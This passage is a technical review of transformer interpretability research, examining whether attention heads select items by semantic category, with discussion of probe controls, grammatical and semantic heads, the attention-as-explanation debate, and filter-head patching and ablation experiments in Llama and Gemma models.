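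In an attention head, they treat the keys as a matrix that acts on the query. Suppose component $\ell$ stands for the property $P_\ell^Q$ in the query and $P_\ell^K$ in the key. Under their rule of combination, the key's property replaces the query's:

$$P_\ell^Q \odot P_\ell^K = P_\ell^K$$

The head then merges all the key properties into one attention property, which every token has to some degree. For the fruit-finding head, this property would be high for "Cherry" and low for "Knife".

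Giunti and Garavaglia treat a key property as more abstract than the corresponding query property whenever the two differ because, they say, the query property implies it. They stipulate this and don't measure it in any model. If a component stood for edibility in the query and for fruit in the key, fruit would count as more abstract than edibility. But $q \cdot k = k \cdot q$, so we could equally treat the query as acting on the key. Edibility would then count as more abstract, even though every logit would stay the same.

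The components themselves are a further problem. Suppose we rotate all of a head's queries and keys by the same rotation $R$, by building it into $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Then

$$(Rq) \cdot (Rk) = q \cdot k$$

and the head attends exactly as before, although the individual components have changed. A head's attention therefore can't determine which property belongs to which component. (In Llama, the adjustment for word order limits which rotations have this effect.)

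Giunti and Garavaglia set aside what makes an assignment of properties correct, and they state that their analysis doesn't depend on how the parameter values arose. We could therefore label the components of a random network and apply the same semantics to it. Their main result about attention is that replacing the softmax with another normalising function preserves its semantic organisation. This result also concerns the architecture, and their account of attention doesn't predict what training will produce.

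### Roles, fillers and interference

*Attention as Binding* comes closer to a claim about learning, because its analogy with vector symbolic architectures holds only under certain conditions. These architectures represent symbols as long vectors. They bind a role to a filler with an operation such as componentwise multiplication, then add several bound pairs together to store them in one vector. Querying that vector with a role recovers the role's filler. In the analogy, attention performs this recovery and the residual stream is the stored sum.

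The paper calls for nearly orthogonal keys, concentrated attention, and normalisation that keeps the geometry of the vectors consistent. Suppose a sentence has one token with a subject key and one with an object key, both of length 1, and the query is five times the subject key. Ignoring the scaling factor, the subject's logit is 5. If the keys are orthogonal, the object's logit is 0 and the subject receives 0.99 of the weight. If the cosine between the keys is 0.8, the object's logit is 4 and the subject receives only 0.73, with the other 0.27 going to the wrong filler. The paper suggests that such interference could explain why models sometimes confuse variables or swap roles.

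An untrained network already meets part of this standard. The cosine between two random vectors with 128 components typically has a magnitude of about 0.09, so the keys of different words in an untrained first layer are nearly orthogonal. Concentrated attention is more informative, because a network that starts with small weights has small logits and spreads its attention almost evenly. But a head that always attends to the previous token also concentrates its attention, without using any role. Near-orthogonal keys for individual words are also the wrong thing to look for in a typed head, since a query for fruit has to match both "cherry" and "peach".

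*Attention as Binding* proposes measurements that depend on training: how well a probe recovers a filler from its role, how quickly recovery worsens as more role-filler pairs share a vector, and how closely a head's operation resembles a known binding operation. The paper predicts that models with a cleaner separation of roles and fillers will reason more consistently, a prediction that could turn out to be false. It reports no results, and positive results would support a claim about roles, not types.

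### A categorical hypothesis that training could refute

A defender of these formalisms could reply that they are languages for stating hypotheses precisely and comparing designs, so they shouldn't have to provide evidence. The enumeration by Khatri and colleagues shows that researchers can use them to compare designs. I think researchers could also use them to state hypotheses precisely, but the objects would have to be semantic types, which they aren't in any of the four category-theoretic works.

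Take a category whose objects are Citrus, Fruit and Food, with an arrow from $A$ to $B$ if every $A$ is a $B$. Fix a list of items, and let $S(A)$ be the items whose logits exceed that of the start-of-text token when the prompt asks for an $A$. Then $S$ is a functor, from types to subsets of the list, exactly when

$$A \to B \quad \text{implies} \quad S(A) \subseteq S(B)$$

If the head selects a lemon when the prompt is to find a citrus, it must also select the lemon when the prompt is to find a fruit. A head with random weights would meet this condition across many lists and types only by chance.

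However, a head could meet the condition trivially by selecting the same items whatever the request, or by selecting nothing. The hypothesis therefore needs a second part, for instance that $S(\text{Fruit})$ and $S(\text{Vehicle})$ are non-empty and share no items when the list contains both kinds.

The functor condition is most useful where people disagree about the right answer. Botanists classify a tomato as a berry and every berry as a fruit, while many cooks would call it neither. A researcher can test a head for consistency on the botanists' hierarchy without deciding who is right. The head may or may not classify a tomato as a berry, but it violates the condition if it classifies the tomato as a berry and not as a fruit.

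## Reading categories from internal vectors and attention patterns

Researchers can examine the first two of the five claims, that categories are decodable and that attention tracks them, without changing anything inside the model. Positive results are easy to get this way, but many can be explained without categories.

### What a probe learns by itself

Suppose a probe labels nouns as fruit or not fruit with 97% accuracy. The vectors may separate fruits from other things, or the probe may have recognised each word and memorised which ones are fruits. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. No property of the word helps with this control task, so the probe has to identify each word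 and learn its label separately. They then computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their main task was to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
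| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do about equally well on the real task. But the large network also learns most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo's vectors than the linear probe's 97.2%.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make the word itself easier to identify.

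Memorising works in this setting because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a fruit probe on nouns it has never seen. No probe can predict a random label for a new word, so accuracy on the control task would drop to chance. The main worry is then that the probe has learned only to detect similarity to known fruits, in which case it might classify "orchard" as a fruit along with "plum". A test set of fruits and vehicles would not reveal this mistake.

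*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as too unlike language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, which rewards memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The vectors contain each word's identity, which is all the control task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids control tasks by measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the vectors, and reports that this works without tuning the probe for selectivity.

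The best control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal vectors from a model's written reasoning will produce a successful patch. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control. A study of fruit lists would need similar controls if the fruit tended to come first.

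### Information that is present and information that is used

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property. Even if that is right, the model may not use the property. The embedding of "cherry" already identifies the word, so a strong enough probe could use the embedding to learn anything that depends on the word, including whether it has a double letter.

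An attention head has access to much less of the residual stream than the probe does, because its keys are much smaller and the key matrix discards most of the stream's directions. If the probe finds fruit along a discarded direction, it could be perfectly accurate even though the head's keys contain nothing about fruit. Training a probe on the keys would be better, but the head's queries might still ignore the direction it found. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead use filter heads as a probe that needs no training.

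### Heads that follow grammar

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested whether attention matches grammatical relations in the 144 heads of BERT, a Google transformer that reads text in both directions. It treated the word that received the most attention as each head's prediction, and compared these predictions with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the fixed-distance rule. For compound nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the rule 70.2%, so position explains almost all of that result.

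In the direct-object head, words that weren't nouns mostly attended to a marker that separates passages of text. This marker received more than half of all attention in the middle layers. Clark and colleagues found that changing this attention hardly affected BERT's output, and suggested that heads attend to the marker when their function doesn't apply. Trained models can therefore learn something like the start-token fallback that a typed head would need.

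*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) found similar grammatical heads in translation models, along with heads that attend according to position and one that attends to the rarest words in a sentence. A rare-word head would pick the fruit from any list in which the fruit was the rarest word. Removing 38 of the 48 heads during fine-tuning lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable functions were the last to be removed.

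Later work suggests that a head may not have one fixed function. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that a head's effect can depend on context and on other heads. Attention maps also contain patterns that reflect no function. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), the softmax forces any head not attending to the relevant token to attend to irrelevant ones.

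### Semantic induction heads

Grammatical relations are quite different from categories like fruit. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that encode relations of meaning in InternLM2-1.8B, a language model with 24 layers of 16 heads. They used AGENDA, a dataset of paragraphs labelled with seven relations between the things mentioned: part-of, compare, used-for, feature-of, hyponym-of, evaluate-for and conjunction. They call a head a semantic induction head if, when it attends to one word, it makes a related word a more likely output. For example, a pen is used for writing, so a head that encodes used-for would make "writing" more likely when it attends to "pen".

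To score a head on one such pair, they first check that it attends to "pen" from some later position, with more than 2.2 times the weight of any other token. They skip the pair if it doesn't. They then convert the output of the head's value-output matrices into a probability $p_k$ for each earlier token $k$ in the text, subtract the average of these probabilities, and replace negative results with zero:

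$$r_k = \max(0,\; p_k - \bar{p}), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{writing}}}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Suppose the text has five earlier tokens, with probabilities 0.30 for "writing" and 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for the others. Subtracting the average, 0.12, leaves only the first two tokens with positive values, 0.18 and 0.08, so the score is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. Ren and colleagues average such scores over positions and pairs. They found between 5 and 15 heads that stood out for each of the seven relations, and some heads stood out for several relations.

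These heads provide little evidence that attention tracks categories. The score mainly measures what a head outputs, but typed selection has to happen when the head matches queries with keys. A head could attend to "pen" for any reason, such as its position, and still get a high score. Ren and colleagues skip the cases where the head attends elsewhere, so the score also doesn't measure how often it attends to the right word. Their printed formula applies the value-output matrices to the vector at the later position instead of the vector at "pen". If their code does the same, the score doesn't measure what the head moves from "pen".

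They also replaced the names of things with capital letters, so that each name would be a single token. The relation then depends on the surrounding text, which helps control for memorised facts. But a letter by itself doesn't indicate whether something is a tool or a fruit, so the experiment can't show that a head responds to the kind of thing a word names.

In another part of the study, Ren and colleagues trained a model from scratch and tested whether it could learn from examples to label "apple, January" as 0 and "April, orange" as 1, which requires distinguishing fruits from months. The model began to succeed after roughly 1,400 training steps, and the scores of some heads started to rise at around 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Ren and colleagues infer that these heads play a crucial role in learning from examples. The timing is compatible with that, but many other parts of a model also change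 early in training.

### Cultural binding heads

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, measured attention more directly and then ran a causal test. In one of their questions, a festival is choosing between two equally experienced presenters for a talk on Feng Shui. The possible answers are the Chinese presenter, the Caucasian American presenter, or either. The benchmark counts the Chinese presenter as the right answer, though Floro and Benedetto take no position on whether it should.

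The study used 847 pairs of prompts about 66 cultural items. In each pair's match prompt, one of the two people has the identity associated with the item, such as Indian for the Holi festival. The mismatch prompt replaces that identity with an unrelated one and leaves the rest unchanged. For every attention head, the study measured how much each identity's tokens attend to the item's tokens.

Floro and Benedetto then trained a logistic regression to distinguish match prompts from mismatch prompts using only these attention measurements. A penalty set most of its coefficients to zero, so it relied on few heads. They trained it five times, each time holding out a fifth of the items with all their prompts, so a classifier trained on Holi prompts was never tested on Holi. They kept the heads that the classifier selected in at least three of the five runs, which left two or three heads in each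 of four instruction-tuned models.

Attention in these heads tracks whether an identity goes with an item. This could reflect a category such as Indian festivals, but it could also reflect association, since "Holi" and "Indian" occur in many of the same texts. The replacement identities are as specific as the originals but less closely associated with the item, so the design can't distinguish between the two explanations.

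For the causal test, Floro and Benedetto set the logits between the associated identity and the item to minus infinity in the selected heads. They measured how much the presence of that identity lowers the odds of the answer "either". In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, it lowered the log odds by 3.45 on average without the intervention, dividing the odds by about 30. With the intervention, the log odds fell by 23.5% less, so the odds were divided by about 14. Across the four models and their base versions, which have no instruction tuning, the intervention reduced this effect on the log odds by between 9% and 23.5%.

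Floro and Benedetto acknowledge some circularity in selecting heads because they distinguish match from mismatch and then testing them on the same distinction. Two controls make the result more convincing. Blocking attention from the unrelated identity didn't weaken the effect in the instruction-tuned models, and none of 400 random sets of heads from the same layers had as large an effect as the selected ones. Still, at least three quarters of the effect remained in every model after the selected heads' attention was blocked. Other components may produce the remainder, or later layers may compensate for the blocked attention.

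The same study illustrates how a model can contain information that doesn't determine what it does. When Floro and Benedetto asked which identity was most associated with an item, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B picked the right one 89% of the time. When they asked whom to choose, it picked that identity only 26% of the time. A probe for these associations could therefore be highly accurate and still predict the model's choices badly. Floro and Benedetto conclude that the model's difficulty is in using the knowledge. But Gemma might instead use the association and still answer "either" because its training favours equal treatment.

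### The dispute over attention as explanation

The word that receives by far the most attention may not be responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks with one attention layer, and neither expectation held consistently.

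In one negative film review, a recurrent network attended mostly to "waste". Jain and Wallace found alternative weights that concentrated on "was" and left the prediction almost unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before attention. The difference makes sense because a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words, so the vector at "was" may already contain much of what "waste" contributes.

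Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. A trained component computes the original weights, while Jain and Wallace chose new ones separately for each review, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score for telling hockey posts from baseball posts fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so other weights could be expected to work too.

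Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. They succeeded, although the new attention weights differed less from the original than those Jain and Wallace had found. To compare the original and alternative weights, they imposed each set on a network that sees each word in isolation. In predicting diabetes from hospital notes, this network had an F1 score of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights had therefore picked out words that were informative by themselves. On a similar task about anaemia, though, the alternative weights worked just as well.

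The two sides partly used different standards. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations, and conceded that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful one. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar middle position, finding that attention predicts importance noisily and that gradient-based rankings often predict it better.

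Later researchers mostly changed how they use the weights. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes methods that also account for the size of the vectors a head moves, since a large weight on a tiny vector has little effect. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention to explain predictions about legal cases, but checks the explanations by removing the sentences with the most attention and seeing whether the predictions change.

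For typed selection, the dispute matters most when someone infers the third claim from the second. We can measure whether a head gives more weight to fruits, and nothing Jain and Wallace found prevents us from doing so. But earlier layers can also move information between positions. In the list "Cherry, Knife, Pants, Ambulance", the vector at "Knife" can contain information about "Cherry" by layer 35, so a head that attends to "Knife" could still help the model answer "Cherry".

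### Repeated words that look like a category

A head can track a category almost perfectly in one set of texts without being sensitive to it. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) describes heads that appear to test whether a word has occurred before, and compares them to Bloom filters, compact data structures that record which items have been added to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes reports one that isn't there.

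Balogh tested the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences that repeat a word, such as "doctor", and on similar sentences without a repeat. One head in the first layer gave an average attention weight of 0.452 from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence, compared with 0.006 from a non-repeated word to a random earlier position. A network with the same architecture but random weights had no such heads, so this behaviour comes from training.

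Now suppose a researcher measures how strongly this head connects fruit words with earlier fruit words in recipes, and vehicle words with earlier vehicle words in news reports. If the recipes keep mentioning the same fruit, the earlier word might be identical in 80% of cases. In the news reports, it might be identical in 10%. With Balogh's averages, the mean weights would be

$$0.8 \times 0.452 + 0.2 \times 0.006 \approx 0.363 \quad \text{for fruits}$$

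$$0.1 \times 0.452 + 0.9 \times 0.006 \approx 0.051 \quad \text{for vehicles}$$

The head would seem to favour fruits by a factor of seven, although it responds only to repetition. Neither random-label controls for probes nor comparison with an untrained network would reveal this. The researcher would have to make repetition equally common in both categories or remove it.

Removing repeated words from a test isn't always enough, because a head that responds to repeats may also respond to similar words. When Balogh replaced the second "doctor" with a synonym like "physician", another of the heads still responded 29% as strongly as it did to exact repeats (about 0.14, against a baseline of 0.009). Its response weakened as the words' embeddings became less similar. Such a head might connect "cherry" to "plum" in a text with no repeated words, and a researcher could easily mistake that for evidence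 of a category. Balogh didn't test categories, but his results imply that a test needs both same-category pairs with dissimilar vectors and different-category pairs with similar vectors.

His own analysis shows that a confound can produce a convincing result. He originally identified four heads of this kind. In one, false alarms increased with the number of different words in the text, closely following the formula for a Bloom filter. But the texts with more different words were also longer. When he fixed the length at 200 tokens, the head gave false alarms every time, even with only five different words, and so did ordinary heads he used for comparison. He concluded that this head simply attends to all earlier text.

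The evidence for the other three is better, though the comparison with Bloom filters may be too literal. Only one of the three follows the formula under the new conditions, and the fit uses five data points, three of which are at 100%. A Bloom filter also needs at least one hash function to record an item, but the fit implies 0.86.

Balogh also replaced the outputs of the four original heads with their averages. Perplexity rose by 9.3% in sentences with repeated words and by 13.0% in sentences without them. If the heads only detected repetition, the increase should have been larger in the sentences with repeated words, so they must have some other function as well.

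## Selecting items by category: the filter-head experiments

Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what attention heads search for and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They worked mainly with Llama-70B.

In every task, the model has to filter a list and then use the remaining items. A typical prompt contains the list "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and a request for the fruit, so the right answer is "Peach". In the other tasks, the model has to give the letter of the matching option, name the first or last match, count the matches, or answer whether there are any. The model filters by a predicate, which is a yes-or-no condition on an item, such as "is a fruit".

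Llama-70B finds the one matching item 99.3% of the time but counts correctly only 67.4%. To keep such errors out of the results, the researchers evaluated their interventions on prompts the model had answered correctly.

### From one head to seventy-nine

Replacing the query of head 19 in layer 35 moves that head's attention from the scooter to the peach, but replacing a single head's query often doesn't change the model's answer. Other heads' queries still select for a vehicle and can outweigh the change. The researchers therefore needed to find a group of heads whose queries, when replaced together, would change the answer.

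They gave each head a mask $m$, which is 1 if the head receives the query from the source run and 0 if it keeps its own:

$$q \leftarrow m\, q_{\text{src}} + (1 - m)\, q_{\text{dest}}$$

The target is the item in the destination list that fits the source request, such as the peach. Let $s(c)$ be the model's output score for item $c$, from which it computes the probability of answering $c$, and let $n$ be the number of items in the list. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the masks, to minimise

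$$\mathcal{L} = -s(\text{target}) + \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{c \neq \text{target}} s(c) + \lambda \sum_{\text{heads}} m$$

The first two terms favour heads that raise the target's score above the scores of the other items. The last term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every head in the group. The best value of $\lambda$ was 0.02, which selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, mostly in the middle layers. The formula doesn't refer to attention patterns, yet the combined attention of the selected heads falls on the items that fit the request. Sen Sharma and colleagues call these heads filter heads. Head 19 of layer 35 has the largest effect by itself. Replacing its query raised the target's output score by 3.55 on average, compared with 1.35 for the next strongest head.

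A causality score measures the effect of the whole group. It is the proportion of prompt pairs in which the target becomes the model's top choice among the items in the destination list. The two lists share no items, and the source answer, the destination answer and the target are all different, so a patch that only copied the source answer would fail, as would one that had no effect.

For object categories, the 79 filter heads had a causality score of 0.863, compared with zero for 79 random heads. The target's output score rose by 9.03 on average, which multiplies its odds against an item with an unchanged score by more than 8,000.

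### Requests that transfer and requests that don't

The researchers located the 79 heads using only requests for object categories, such as fruits and vehicles. They tested the same heads on other requests, such as finding the actor among Neymar, Hillary Clinton and Clint Eastwood. They repeated the procedure in three other models, locating a new group of heads in each.

| Request | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B | Gemma-9B | Llama-8B |
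|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| Profession | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.756 |
| Landmark's country | 0.576 | 0.410 | – | – |
| Landmark's country, with reminder | 0.670 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 | – | – |
| Nationality, with reminder | 0.625 | 0.404 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 | 0.018 | – | – |

Most of these scores come from a single sample of 512 pairs, so the gap of under three points between object categories and professions in Llama-70B could be due to chance. The lower scores for countries and nationalities need an explanation, because Llama-70B answers at least 99% of these questions correctly without intervention.

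Part of the explanation may be that the keys don't contain the person's nationality. The list comes before the question, so the vector at "Jet Li" can't depend on what the question will ask. If earlier layers haven't added his nationality by the time the filter heads compute their keys, no query can find it there. Adding a reminder before the list, such as "Recall the nationality of these people:", raised both scores in Llama-70B by roughly ten points. In type-system terms, the model seems to assign "fruit" to a peach by default, but assigns nationalities to people less reliably. Even with the reminder, about a third of the transfers failed, so the model probably also finds nationalities in some other way.

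The rhyme result is a useful control. The model answered the tested questions correctly, but the filter heads still had almost no effect, so they don't simply point to whichever item is the right answer. They seem to respond to meaning, but a head could do that by testing for a type or by measuring similarity in meaning.

The heads also work when the prompt's language or format changes. In Gemma-27B, a query saved from an English prompt scored 0.852 when transferred to a Thai prompt, compared with 0.824 between two English prompts. Across all 25 combinations of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, scores ranged from 0.760 to 0.852. Whether the items appeared as bullet points or on a single line made almost no difference. Sen Sharma and colleagues report similar robustness in Llama-70B, where causality also stayed near 0.8 with seven wrong items in the list.

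Transfer between tasks was less consistent. Heads located with one of the four selection tasks usually worked for the others, with scores of at least 0.7, although heads located with the multiple-choice task did worse. But queries saved from prompts that ask for the first or last match transferred poorly to other tasks. These queries probably combine the category with the instruction about which match to choose.

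### What the saved query contains

A query can encode more than a category, and some of that other information would also produce high causality scores. For example, the query from the cherry prompt might encode "cherry" and match "peach" better than "phone" because peaches resemble cherries. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with source prompts that ask for a category with no members in the list. Causality was still 0.80, so the query doesn't need to encode an example from the list.

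Some queries also contained the position of the source answer. When a transfer failed, the model sometimes chose the item at the same position in the destination list. To reduce this effect, the researchers made several versions of each source prompt with the answer in different positions and averaged the queries. The main results use this averaging, which raised causality by 7 to 10 points.

Similarity to the word "fruit" is harder to exclude. The source prompt contains that word even if its list contains no fruit, and a head that scored items by their similarity to that word would also prefer a peach to a bus, a scooter, a phone or a pen. Some lists may have been harder, since one of the Thai examples includes a turnip, which is edible but not a fruit. But Sen Sharma and colleagues don't report separate scores for lists with close alternatives.

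Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of these transfers. The closest work is *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which identified filter heads again using 2,000 prompts and includes results for Qwen, a different model family. The paper found a single direction in query-key space for each of five categories. Intervening on these directions shifted some but not all of the attention, which suggests that the heads also use features the method didn't capture. This intervention comes closer to changing only the category than replacing a whole query does, and its effect is correspondingly less complete.

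#### Swapping the keys

If a filter head compares a query with the properties of items, changing the items' keys should also redirect its attention. Suppose the destination list contains a peach and a watch, and the head has received the query for fruit. The researchers swap the two items' keys and leave everything else unchanged. If the keys carry the property that the query matches, the head should now attend to the watch.

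The model chose the item with the swapped key in 432 of 552 examples, a causality score of 0.783. In this example it would answer "Watch", although a watch fits neither the source request nor the destination request. The result also illustrates that where a head reads is separate from what it moves, because the swapped key makes the head read from "Watch" while the value there still belongs to the watch. Because the experiment moves the whole key, it shows that the matched property is in the key, but not that the property is a category.

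It is less clear what information the filter heads pass on. Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the heads' outputs between prompts that contained the same items in different orders. Copying raised the scores of both the source prompt's answer and the item that had taken its place in the reordered list. This suggests that the heads output both the item's identity and its position, but the researchers call the findings somewhat inconclusive. Earlier filter heads might instead be passing the predicate to later ones. The experiment didn't test whether the output contains the item's category.

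#### Adding two queries

The researchers also added the query for fruit to the query for vehicle and inserted the sum into a prompt that asked for something else. The list in the prompt contained one item that was a fruit or a vehicle, and the model chose it in 334 of 512 cases (0.65). They conclude that adding queries produces the predicate "is a fruit or a vehicle".

The result is roughly what the attention formula would lead us to expect. For any key $k$,

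$$(q_1 + q_2) \cdot k = q_1 \cdot k + q_2 \cdot k$$

If each query gives matching items an attention logit of 4 and all others 0, the sum of the queries gives 4 to a peach, 4 to a scooter and 0 to a phone. A head that measured similarity would do the same.

Adding queries would stop behaving like "or" if the categories overlapped. For example, the predicates could be "is a fruit" and "is red", and the list could contain a cherry, a banana and a fire engine. With the same logits, the cherry would score 8 and the other two would score 4 each, so the cherry would receive about 96% of the attention. A logical "or" would accept all three equally. The experiment couldn't reveal this difference because fruits and vehicles don't overlap.

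#### A probe that needs no training

The same comparison between queries and keys can classify words. Sen Sharma and colleagues saved one query from head 19 in layer 35 for each of 16 object classes. To classify a vector $h$, they choose the class whose query has the largest dot product with the key that the head would compute from it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\text{class}} \left( q_{\text{class}} \cdot W_K h \right)$$

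They report strong accuracy on 238 objects. The probe has no parameters of its own to train, so it can't memorise labels as the large network in Hewitt and Liang's experiment did. But it always returns one of the 16 classes. Given the vector for "orchard", it would return the highest-scoring class even if none fitted.

### What the model loses without filter heads

A patch can show that a group of heads is able to change the answer, even if the model has other ways of reaching it. The researchers ablated the filter heads located for each task to test whether the model needs them. The model had answered all the prompts correctly before the ablation.

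| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy without filter heads (%) | Accuracy without random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the matching item | 79 | 22.5 | 99.6 |
| Give the letter of the matching item | 45 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Find the first match | 81 | 13.1 | 97.3 |
| Find the last match | 145 | 9.2 | 99.4 |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| Check whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

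Without the 79 filter heads, the model finds the matching item about as often as it would by guessing among five items. The drop is specific to these heads, since disabling 79 heads that encode a task from worked examples still left accuracy at 88.3%. Only seven heads belonged to both groups.

The multiple-choice result suggests that disabling the heads does more than remove category information. A model that had lost only the category could still guess among the six letters and be right about 17% of the time, far above the observed 0.4%. The intervention may also prevent the model from retrieving any option.

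Counting and checking for a match barely depend on the filter heads, even though both require the model to know which items belong to the category. To count the vehicles among a trombone, a flute, a guitar, a train and a car, the model has to distinguish the last two from the instruments. It must therefore have other ways of using categories. Checking is the task most similar to rejecting a type error, since the correct answer may be that nothing fits, but even the heads located for checking had little causal effect on that task.

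### When the question comes first

The results so far come from prompts that give the list before the question. Llama-70B is equally accurate when the question comes first, finding the right item 99.3% of the time. But transferring the query had almost no effect on the answer when the question came first in both the source and destination prompts. In Gemma-27B, the causality score fell from 0.824 to 0.055.

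The order of the request and the items matters because each token can read only from earlier tokens. If the request comes first, the model can check each item against it immediately. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) describes a similar effect in questions about a passage of text. When the answer options come before the passage, the model encodes them without information from it. The passage then accounts for 0.335 of the total importance on a gradient-based measure, compared with 0.797 when it comes first.

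Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that, when the question comes first, the model adds a mark to the vector of each item that fits the request. At the end of the prompt, it only has to find the marked item. They compare this method to eager evaluation in programming, which performs a computation as soon as possible, and the other method to lazy evaluation, which delays a computation until something needs its result.

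To test this, they first tried to remove the marks by replacing the vectors at each item with vectors for the same word in a neutral text that contained no request. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first, but was still 96.1% when it came last. Since 46.1% is well above guessing, the model probably doesn't rely only on the marks. The 96.1% also suggests that when the question comes last, as it usually does, the model represents the items without much help from the rest of the list.

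#### Planting a mark on the wrong item

The most decisive experiment by Sen Sharma and colleagues has two parts and moves the mark to an item that was not requested. In an example from their conference slides, one prompt asks for the vehicle and another asks for the fruit. Both prompts then give the same list: watch, peach, truck, monkey, knife.

1. The researchers copy the residual stream at the last two tokens, in a single layer, from one run to the other. In an early layer, this transfers the request. In a late layer, it transfers the finished answer.
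2. They replace the vectors at "Monkey", in every layer, with those from a third run that asked for an animal. "Monkey" now has the mark for a match. They replace the vectors at every other item with those from runs in which that item didn't match, such as a run that asked for furniture in the case of the watch.

If the model compares the items with the request at the end, it should answer "Peach" or "Truck", depending on which request it follows. If it searches for the mark, it should answer "Monkey". When the question came first and the researchers copied the residual stream in an early or middle layer, the model consistently chose the item with the planted mark. When the question came last, planting the mark had almost no effect.

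The planted information must represent something closer to "this item matches the request" than to "a monkey is an animal", because neither request was for an animal. A head at the end of the prompt that uses this mark needs no query for fruit or vehicle, since the model has already made the comparison at each item's position. The experiment doesn't identify which components make that comparison. They might be attention heads that bring information about the request to each item's position, or feed-forward networks that combine the request with the model's stored information about the item.

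The two methods can operate together. In Llama-70B, queries saved from prompts with the question first had a causality score of 0.398 in prompts with the question last, so they still contained some of the predicate. The same transfer scored only 0.190 in Gemma-27B, but the reverse transfer, from question-last to question-first prompts, scored 0.412. A category query can therefore sometimes change Gemma's answer even when the items are already marked.

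The thesis that heads select typed arguments describes only the first of these methods. A function that takes a Fruit requires the same type of argument whether the program mentions the cherry before or after the function. Llama-70B also gives the same answers whether the question comes before or after the items, but the order changes which mechanism it mainly relies on.

### Predicates and type demands

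Sen Sharma and colleagues compare filter heads with the *filter* function in programming, which takes a predicate and a list and returns the items that satisfy the predicate. Its type is

$$\text{filter} : (A \to \text{Bool}) \times \text{List}(A) \to \text{List}(A)$$

where Bool is the type whose only values are true and false. If the list contains items of type Object, the predicate "is a fruit" is a function from Object to Bool, and the result is again a list of Objects. The type checker knows nothing about fruit here. Even after filtering, it would refuse to pass an item from the result to *juice*, which requires a Fruit, unless the programmer added a conversion. If the comparison with *filter* is accurate, "fruit" is a value that the prompt supplies to the head, and the type that the operation requires is only Object.

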